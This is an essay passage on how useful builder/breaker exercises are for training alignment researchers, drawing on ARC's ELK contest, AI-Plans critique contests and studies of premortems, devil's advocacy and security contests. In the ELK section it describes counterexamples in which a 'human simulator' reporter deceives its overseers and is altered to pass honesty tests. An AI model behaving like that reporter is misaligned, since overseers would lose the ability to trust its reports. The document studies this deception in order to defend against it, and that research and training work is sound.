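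The reviewer found the worst-case standard strange and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each was likely to reduce the danger. So people can learn a lot from the method without accepting its standard of proof, which is weak evidence against the fear that players come away believing any proposal that can be broken is worthless.

### A contest with 197 entries

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a public contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It was in effect a very large game, with the public as Builder and ARC as Breaker. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

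Entrants could win a prize in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s ELK contest without solving the problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the counterexamples ARC already had, and a proposal qualified if ARC needed a new one to break it. Entrants could also argue that the situation in an existing counterexample was impossible, or win a prize for a new counterexample of their own. Whenever ARC published another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to address it too.

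A facilitator could easily copy this rule by keeping a list of the breaks found so far and counting a proposal as a success if the Breaker needs a new break to defeat it. Trainees could then succeed as Builders even if none of their proposals survives, which would give them a reason to keep proposing.

The results are a rough measure of ability, though. ARC admits to many fuzzy judgment calls, slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and mistakes that it had no time to correct. It warns that failing to win a prize is not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. ARC also set the problem, found the breaks and decided which of them were new. Even ARC had trouble classifying some breaks, because they had the same structure as a published counterexample but were not technically the same.

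Most of the breaks were new versions of the human simulator. An entrant would invent a test that the simulator should fail, and ARC would describe an altered simulator that passed. For example, one group of proposals rewarded reporters that gave different answers in two situations that look the same on camera. The altered simulator picks at random among the stories that fit the video, so its answers vary too. Other entrants penalised reporters that made it easy to extract a model of human behaviour, and ARC replied with a simulator whose workings are scrambled. More generally, ARC recommends that Breakers look for a case in which the model does exactly what its score rewards and nothing else.

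The human simulator recurs across many different proposals partly because ARC's test cases allow honest translation to be far more complicated and slower than simulating a human. The simulator can therefore be given many extra tricks and still be simpler and faster than the honest reporter. Because the breaks share this assumption, they aren't independent evidence of a core difficulty, and a Builder would do better to challenge the assumption than to design another test.

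ARC was surprised by how many people had the same ideas. It credits 29 entries by name under six winning strategies, and 16 of them use the same strategy, which rewards the reporter for giving answers that another AI finds useful. This fits Wentworth's impression that newcomers start from the same few ideas. But the entrants had all read the same report, and they weren't all newcomers. Demski won a prize, and two of the 16 entries came from Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, who had both commented on the report before publication. Experienced people also converge, at least when they start from the same document.

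In a discussion of the contest, Karnofsky said he had spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. He had almost no formal technical education but had talked about AI safety a great deal. He wasn't excited about the proposals as solutions. His aim had been to understand the problem well enough to nitpick the report, and he thought he had managed that. An experienced alignment researcher in the same discussion reported needing about five hours to get to know the report and one more to produce a proposal and a counterexample to it.

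One of ARC's researchers suggested identifying talent by how long people take to produce a decent proposal. A technically trained newcomer who managed it in about 30 hours, including reading and asking questions, would be a pretty good fit for alignment research. Someone who had already thought about alignment a lot should need only two to eight hours. The researcher stressed that people who took longer might be good too. A programme could use the same measure to test its training by checking whether trainees need fewer hours than similar people without the training to produce a qualifying proposal on a problem new to both groups.

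### Whether entrants went on to alignment work

ARC said in the contest rules that it wanted to help people understand its research method. But Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. These aims make the winners' later careers hard to interpret. If many of them became alignment researchers, the contest might have trained them, or it might only have identified people already suited to the work. Some, like Demski, were doing alignment research before the contest began.

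The reviewer under ARC's announcement describes inviting a friend to Berkeley in January 2022 to work on the problem together. The friend got to know the people working on AI safety there, moved to Berkeley to learn more, and had become a research resident at Anthropic by the time of the review. The reviewer thinks this greatly sped up the friend's career. The reviewer also guesses that at least a hundred people engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than five hundred.

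The contest probably helped one person enter the field, since the friend might not have come without it. But a different open problem with prize money and a lively group around it might have worked just as well. To say that playing Builder made the difference, one would need to know what happened to entrants who spent the same months in Berkeley on something else.

### Programmes since 2022

MATS, the field's best-known fellowship, kept the method in its curriculum. In 2023 one of its directors described a three-part model of research training: broad reading, detailed work on testable hypotheses, and originality. The director put builder/breaker play under originality, along with exercises such as imagining unlimited computing power. MATS had run workshops on research strategy the previous winter and planned more on originality for the summer. This shows that MATS's leaders thought the method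 worth teaching, but not what their fellows learned from it.

Local groups have used the game tree too. One organiser advertised a two-hour session after coming across the exercise at an effective altruism conference. The organiser warned in the invitation that it might not work as well for people without a basic understanding of AI safety. Subramani also found that it worked less well for such people.

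AI-Plans, a website that collects plans for aligning AI, has concentrated on the Breaker role. It says its contests for critiques of these plans have received more than 110 submissions. In the September 2023 contest, participants argued both for and against each strength or weakness they had identified, and then partners looked for faulty logic and missing evidence in each other's arguments. This is a sensible protection against false breaks, because critics have to consider why an objection might fail before being rewarded for it.

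The judges scored accuracy, evidence, insight and communication. AI-Plans' *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* announced a panel for the December contest that included Soares and Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind. According to AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*, the judges read the critiques without seeing who wrote them, so a critic's reputation couldn't help. This is better than having mentors judge their own trainees, but it still measures only how good the critiques seemed to the judges. AI-Plans intended to hold a contest every two months, which would have let it check whether returning participants' scores were improving.

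Training programmes have reported very little for 2025 and 2026. MATS's theory streams and the fellowships in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, don't seem to have published any measurements of what such exercises achieve. The most ambitious attempt was a five-week, part-time programme that AI-Plans ran from August 2025, with Demski as one of the mentors. It focused on what AI-Plans calls the hard part of alignment, finding methods that will still work for superintelligent systems. *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* announced that teams of three to five would submit a proposal, get feedback, and be assessed partly on how well they improved it. This is an unusually good criterion for a training programme because it rewards improving an idea as well as coming up with one.

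*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a programme in which about 15 of the 298 people who signed up (5%) took part. The organiser, Kabir Kumar, blames his own planning. The programme started two weeks late, partly because its research guides took far more reading and mathematics than he had expected. He had also promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, thinking that he could delegate most of it. But he found that he was the only person on his team who met all three requirements for giving it: understanding what alignment research requires, communicating well and being free for several hours a day.

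AI-Plans had run into a similar shortage before. In *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*, it was still asking for volunteers to judge the last 11 of more than 40 critiques from an earlier contest. It is easy to collect proposals and objections but hard to find enough people who can judge their quality. For his next programme, Kumar plans to promise feedback to only the first 50 applicants.

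## Measured effects of similar exercises in other fields

Nobody seems to have measured what propose-and-break exercises do for alignment trainees, but researchers in other fields have tested exercises with some of the same parts. Their results are easy to misread because an exercise can make people less confident in a plan, help them think of more objections, or lead them to a better decision, and many studies measure only one of these effects. A Breaker who rejects everything will lower people's confidence and produce plenty of objections, but may not improve their decisions.

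### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team goes over its plan, and the leader then announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. The members separately write down every reason they can think of, then share their lists. The project manager uses the lists to strengthen the plan. Christiano does something similar when he starts from a bad outcome and tries to work out how his algorithm led to it.

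Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the premortem, cited only one study in its favour. According to Collins's *The premortem*, that 1989 study found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened than when they considered that it might. Klein described this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify the reasons correctly, but the researchers had counted the reasons without assessing their quality.

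Klein later helped test the premortem's effect on confidence. In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Neither change shows whether the plan was good. A Builder's confidence may recover in the same way after a patch, so it's worth checking whether the patch removes the break.

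*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a plan for responding to a possible security breach at their university. Some imagined that the plan had failed (a premortem), some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, with an effect size of d = 0.81 (measured in standard deviations, where 0.8 is usually considered large). In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. This is mildly encouraging for trainees who have to play both roles themselves, although such a small experiment could easily miss a moderate difference.

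Listing reasons for failure doesn't always reduce overconfidence. An earlier study reported that students made more realistic predictions about an exam after listing reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to replicate this. Their students didn't do a full premortem, but the result may still apply to a Breaker who only lists possible problems.

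The best evidence that premortems produce better objections comes from an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Collins reports that Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned them to teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members who didn't know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted only those that scored above 70 on both. The plausibility score is relevant here because a good Breaker's objections must also be plausible. Teams that did a premortem found significantly more qualifying risks than teams that brainstormed, and they also suggested better changes to the plan.

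The plan came from a real project in which serious risks had gone unnoticed until it was too late, and the premortem teams also found more of these risks. The judges could therefore compare answers with the project's known risks instead of relying only on plausibility, as judges of an alignment exercise would have to. The method may well help theorists think of more failures, but nobody can check in advance which of those failures will happen.

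Researchers at Michigan Technological University also measured how well teams performed. They had 52 Army cadets complete six timed field challenges in teams. The teams planned half the challenges with a short premortem and half in the usual military way. After a premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and neither the planning nor the challenge took longer. This is evidence that premortems improved results, but on tasks where the cadets could see within minutes whether a plan was working.

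The same researchers compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. When 72 people assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. When 82 other people assessed an unfamiliar, complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons. A group that always judges proposals by a worst-case standard could therefore try an occasional round in which everyone assumes the proposal has already failed and someone has to explain why.

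The largest set of experiments gives a good reason not to measure confidence alone. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. The participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants who did premortems also blamed more of their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to try to improve their results.

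A game tree could show the same bias if Builders find it more comfortable to lose to a reckless rival lab than to a flaw in their own training method. Langosco's oracle plan failed because of such a rival, and that was a good break, so a facilitator can't just ban outside causes. When a branch ends with an outside cause, it would be better to ask whether the Builder could have prepared for it, and then whether anyone has looked for a failure inside the system.

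### Assigned and sincere critics

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option whether or not she believes her arguments. Breakers are in much the same position when a facilitator assigns them the role.

Charles Schwenk reviewed the research on devil's advocates in 1990. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that in past research both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improved group performance compared with taking expert advice without any conflict. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also has to offer a counterproposal.

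This is more relevant than a drop in confidence, because it concerns the decision itself. But the comparison is with expert advice that nobody challenges. Trainees who would otherwise accept a senior researcher's plan without discussion are probably better off with a Breaker. The research is less informative about peers who already argue with one another.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, thinks role-playing is a poor substitute for real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) presents her view that people want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it. To test whether this is possible, Nemeth and colleagues gave participants the same arguments either from someone who believed them or from someone playing devil's advocate, then had participants list their thoughts. Those who heard the devil's advocate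 mostly thought of further support for their original view.

The devil's advocate may have worked less well than the sincere dissenter because participants didn't know what the advocate really believed. In another experiment in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues therefore told some participants the advocate's real position, which sometimes matched the assigned one. They also looked at participants' thoughts and at the quantity and quality of their solutions. The sincere dissenter still had the better effect.

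In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly disagrees with you has "a stimulating quality for your own thinking", but that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that challenging a unanimous majority can free people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

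Her results don't contradict Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. This supports Langosco's demand that players do both steps of a propose-and-break exercise in earnest. Instead of assigning trainees a proposal to attack, a facilitator could let them read all the proposals and choose one they doubt.

But a sincere Breaker can be just as wrong as one who is pretending, and a reflexive pessimist sincerely doubts everything. Nemeth's point about mistaken challengers is reassuring only if the group later notices the mistake. People in her experiments thought for themselves after hearing a dissenting view, whereas players building a game tree may immediately record that view as a break.

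Dissent can also help by bringing out what people already know. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes a problem in which each team member has a different clue, and the team can find the best option only by combining the clues. Teams often fail, partly because members don't share what only they know. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion.

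This part should carry over to alignment theory. One trainee may know how labs pay raters and another how networks store information, and arguing may lead them to combine what they know. But if the proposal depends on how a far more capable system would behave, nobody in a group of trainees has the information needed to judge it.

### Breakers who have also built

The programming contest Build It, Break It, Fix It is the closest match here to propose-and-break exercises. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes contests with 116 teams. Each team had about two weeks to write a secure program, another two weeks or so to attack the other teams' programs, and then a chance to fix its own. In one contest, teams had to write software for a bank and its cash machines that would stay secure even if an attacker could read and change the messages between them.

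Teams that had produced a working program found an average of 5.4 more security bugs in other people's programs than teams that hadn't (p = 0.012), after adjusting for team size and the contest they entered. The researchers think this makes sense because building a system helps people see how a similar one could fail. If they are right, trainees should play Builder before Breaker.

However, the comparison is less helpful than it looks, because it is mostly between teams that could write the program and teams that couldn't. Of the 108 teams in this analysis, 93 had qualified as builders, 12 had tried and failed to, and only three hadn't tried. Better programmers are probably better at finding bugs anyway, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing whether building helps would require randomly assigning teams to build or to do something else first.

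*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) added another contest to the earlier data and found a smaller advantage of 4.0 bugs (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 7.92). Because the data overlap, this isn't an independent replication. In both analyses the advantage was for security bugs only. The difference in total scores, which also counted ordinary errors, wasn't statistically significant.

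Each additional team member was associated with about one more security bug found. The researchers explain that people can easily divide the search for errors in a program, while writing the program takes more coordination. A facilitator with five trainees might therefore do better with two Builders and three Breakers who attack separately than with one large discussion.

The contest also had an automatic judge, which alignment exercises lack. To report an ordinary error, a team had to submit a test that the target program failed and a reference program passed. In the first contest, the judge rejected 15,314 of 24,796 reports, or 62%. Across the three contests that Parker and colleagues cover, it rejected 57%. Most participants had just finished a series of cybersecurity courses and had about ten years of programming experience.

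These figures aren't a false-break rate, because many of the targets had real bugs, and teams could easily submit tests they weren't sure of. The judge also couldn't confirm every kind of real flaw. The figures still show how many mistaken claims a group of fairly skilled Breakers can make when claims are easy to submit. Claims are even easier to make in a game tree, where all 57% would have stayed in the record.

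The judge couldn't tell whether two reports described the same bug, so the organisers left the builders to work that out. If one fix resolved several reports, the team lost points only once. This is the same rule as merging two breaks when one patch would remove both. In the first contest, 375 fixes resolved 2,252 reports, about six reports per fix. A group that counts objections without trying to patch them could overestimate the number of separate flaws by a similar factor.

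Fixes in the first contest covered only 23% of the accepted bug reports, and many teams fixed nothing. The organisers suspected that teams with no hope of winning had lost interest, so they offered prizes to lower-ranked teams in a later contest. Participation in fixing didn't increase. Trainees may lose interest in patching for the same reason, and a small reward might not help.

The researchers compared teams within each contest and didn't test people before and after, so the results don't show that the contest made anyone better at building or breaking. They do suggest that it matters to get prompt corrections from a judge whose rulings don't depend on how persuasive people are, as the breakers did. Alignment trainees can practise under those conditions only on problems that have known answers.

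### Trying a problem before the lesson

Research on "productive failure" measures what people learn, which is closer to the purpose of training. Students try to solve a problem that needs a concept they haven't learned, usually fail, and then get a lesson on it. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined the results of 53 studies, which made 166 comparisons between this order and the usual one, in which the lesson comes first. Students who tried the problem first learned more, with an effect size g of 0.36 (like d, g is in standard deviations, but it is corrected for small samples). An average student in the problem-first group would score higher than about 64% of the other group.

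*Those who fail productively are all the wiser*, a 2021 news release from ETH Zurich, describes a course in which students could choose to attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did so. Their success rate was 20% higher than the usual pass rate of 55%, and they got considerably better marks. This is much weaker evidence than the meta-analysis, because the students chose to do the extra work and many of them would probably have done well without it.

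Both groups of students in the meta-analysis got the lesson, and only the order differed. The lesson is there because students may not discover the right concept by themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that trainees benefit from proposing something and watching it break if no instruction follows.

When a failure is already known, a facilitator can explain it after trainees have made their own attempt. For example, trainees could spend an hour designing a way to train an honest reporter, and only then read how Christiano and colleagues used the human simulator to break similar ideas. Classroom evidence supports this order fairly directly, and it also supports leaving published objections until after the first attempt.

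Research on productive failure gives much less support to long sessions on open problems, because nobody can follow a failed attempt with a lesson on the right solution. Thomas Kwa felt that his team at MIRI had learned very little from dropping one direction after another. One reason may have been that nobody could show the team an approach that worked, although his mentor could sometimes explain why one failed.

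### Drawing the argument

A game tree is a kind of argument diagram, and there is some evidence that drawing them improves reasoning. In *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, van Gelder (2015) suggests that they help because a picture makes a complex argument easier to handle.

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, tested a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. The students worked in groups of two or three to diagram arguments from philosophy papers, with the conclusion at the top, reasons and objections below it, and dashed boxes around assumptions the author hadn't stated. Over the semester, 105 seminar students improved by an average of 2.6 questions on the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test (LSAT). The 56 students in the comparison group improved by about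 half a question. The effect size was 0.71.

Students weren't assigned to the seminar at random, but many in the comparison group had wanted a place and didn't get one, which makes the groups more alike. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduces the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5.

A grader also compared 15 essays from the seminar with 44 from a large introductory philosophy course, without knowing who had written them. The seminar essays were better structured and more accurate, and they showed a better understanding of the arguments (d = 0.87).

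Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagrams, because the students also did at least ten hours of argument analysis a week and got individual written feedback on it. Some earlier studies had found similar effects, but many of them had no comparison group and most used a less reliable test. Recent studies that also used the LSAT found only slight improvements. An effect of 0.71 is therefore probably near the top of what one could expect, and it took around 120 hours, compared with the two hours or so that Wentworth's trainees spent on their trees in late 2022.

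Students in the seminar did perform better on a test whose questions looked quite different from the exercises. But an LSAT question has a correct answer, and so, more or less, does a question about what a philosopher is arguing. The instructors could often give students a model diagram to compare with their own. A facilitator can't provide a model answer when the question is whether a proposal would make an AI safe.

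In their argument trees, the students often drew two premises as separate reasons when the argument needed both, or the other way round. A Builder who makes this mistake gets her proposal's safety margin wrong. The students also often left out important assumptions. A facilitator can correct both kinds of error without knowing whether the proposal works.

The seminar may also help with Subramani's complaint that players need to know so much already. Its students spent the first four weeks filling in gaps in diagrams somebody else had drawn, with less and less help, before drawing any from scratch. A beginner could likewise fill in a missing break or assumption in part of ARC's report before building a tree of her own.

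### What carries over without feedback

| Exercise | Resembles | Confidence | Objections | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Telling a failure story | Lower in most studies | More, and better in one experiment with professionals | Fewer fouls by cadets; no extra action in four other studies |
| Devil's advocate | Assigned Breaker | No data | Less fresh thinking than with a sincere critic | Better judgments than with unchallenged advice |
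| Build It, Break It, Fix It | Whole game | No data | 4.0 to 5.4 more security bugs found by qualified builders | No data on learning |
| Problem before lesson | Attempt, then explanation | No data | No data | More learning (g = 0.36) |
| Argument diagrams | Game tree | No data | No data | Better reasoning scores (d = 0.71) |

The gains in the last column all come from settings with some standard for what counts as a good result. For example, cadets can see a foul, and students can get a test question wrong. People can also learn there which of their objections tend to be right, but only if situations are similar enough for lessons to carry over and feedback comes soon enough to connect it with the decision. Theorists who study systems far beyond present ones can't count on either similar situations or prompt feedback.

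An exercise can lower trainees' confidence and lengthen their list of objections without giving them feedback. These are therefore the most likely effects of a propose-and-break exercise, and an indiscriminate Breaker would also produce them. The exercise could still improve trainees' judgment, but less confident trainees and a fuller tree aren't evidence that it does.

Groups that can't check a Breaker's claims may also start to judge the Breaker by manner. Someone who dismisses proposals quickly and harshly can easily seem more perceptive than someone who says a plan might work, and trainees who want to seem perceptive will notice. A facilitator can test for this by having the group rate each Breaker's insight before revealing how many planted arguments that Breaker judged correctly.

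People can misjudge their own ability even with excellent feedback. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of 18.8 years of experience. Although they had official ratings of their strength, they claimed on average to be 89 points better than those ratings. A player who is 89 points stronger than an opponent would expect to score about 63% in a match between them.

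If experienced chess players misjudge their strength despite having a published rating, trainees without one are unlikely to do better. Those players may still have learned to choose better moves, which is a different skill from rating oneself. The same could be true of trainees, so a programme should test whether they can recognise a bad argument instead of asking whether they feel they have improved.

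An organiser could test the exercise directly by randomly assigning trainees to play the game or read good records of it, then having everyone judge the same planted arguments, but it would be difficult to find enough trainees. The organiser would need about 65 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Princeton seminar's at the usual 5% significance level, and about 245 for an effect the size of productive failure's. A programme with a dozen participants, like Wentworth's in the summer of 2022, would have only about a 20% chance of detecting even the larger effect, so several programmes would have to run the same test and pool their results.
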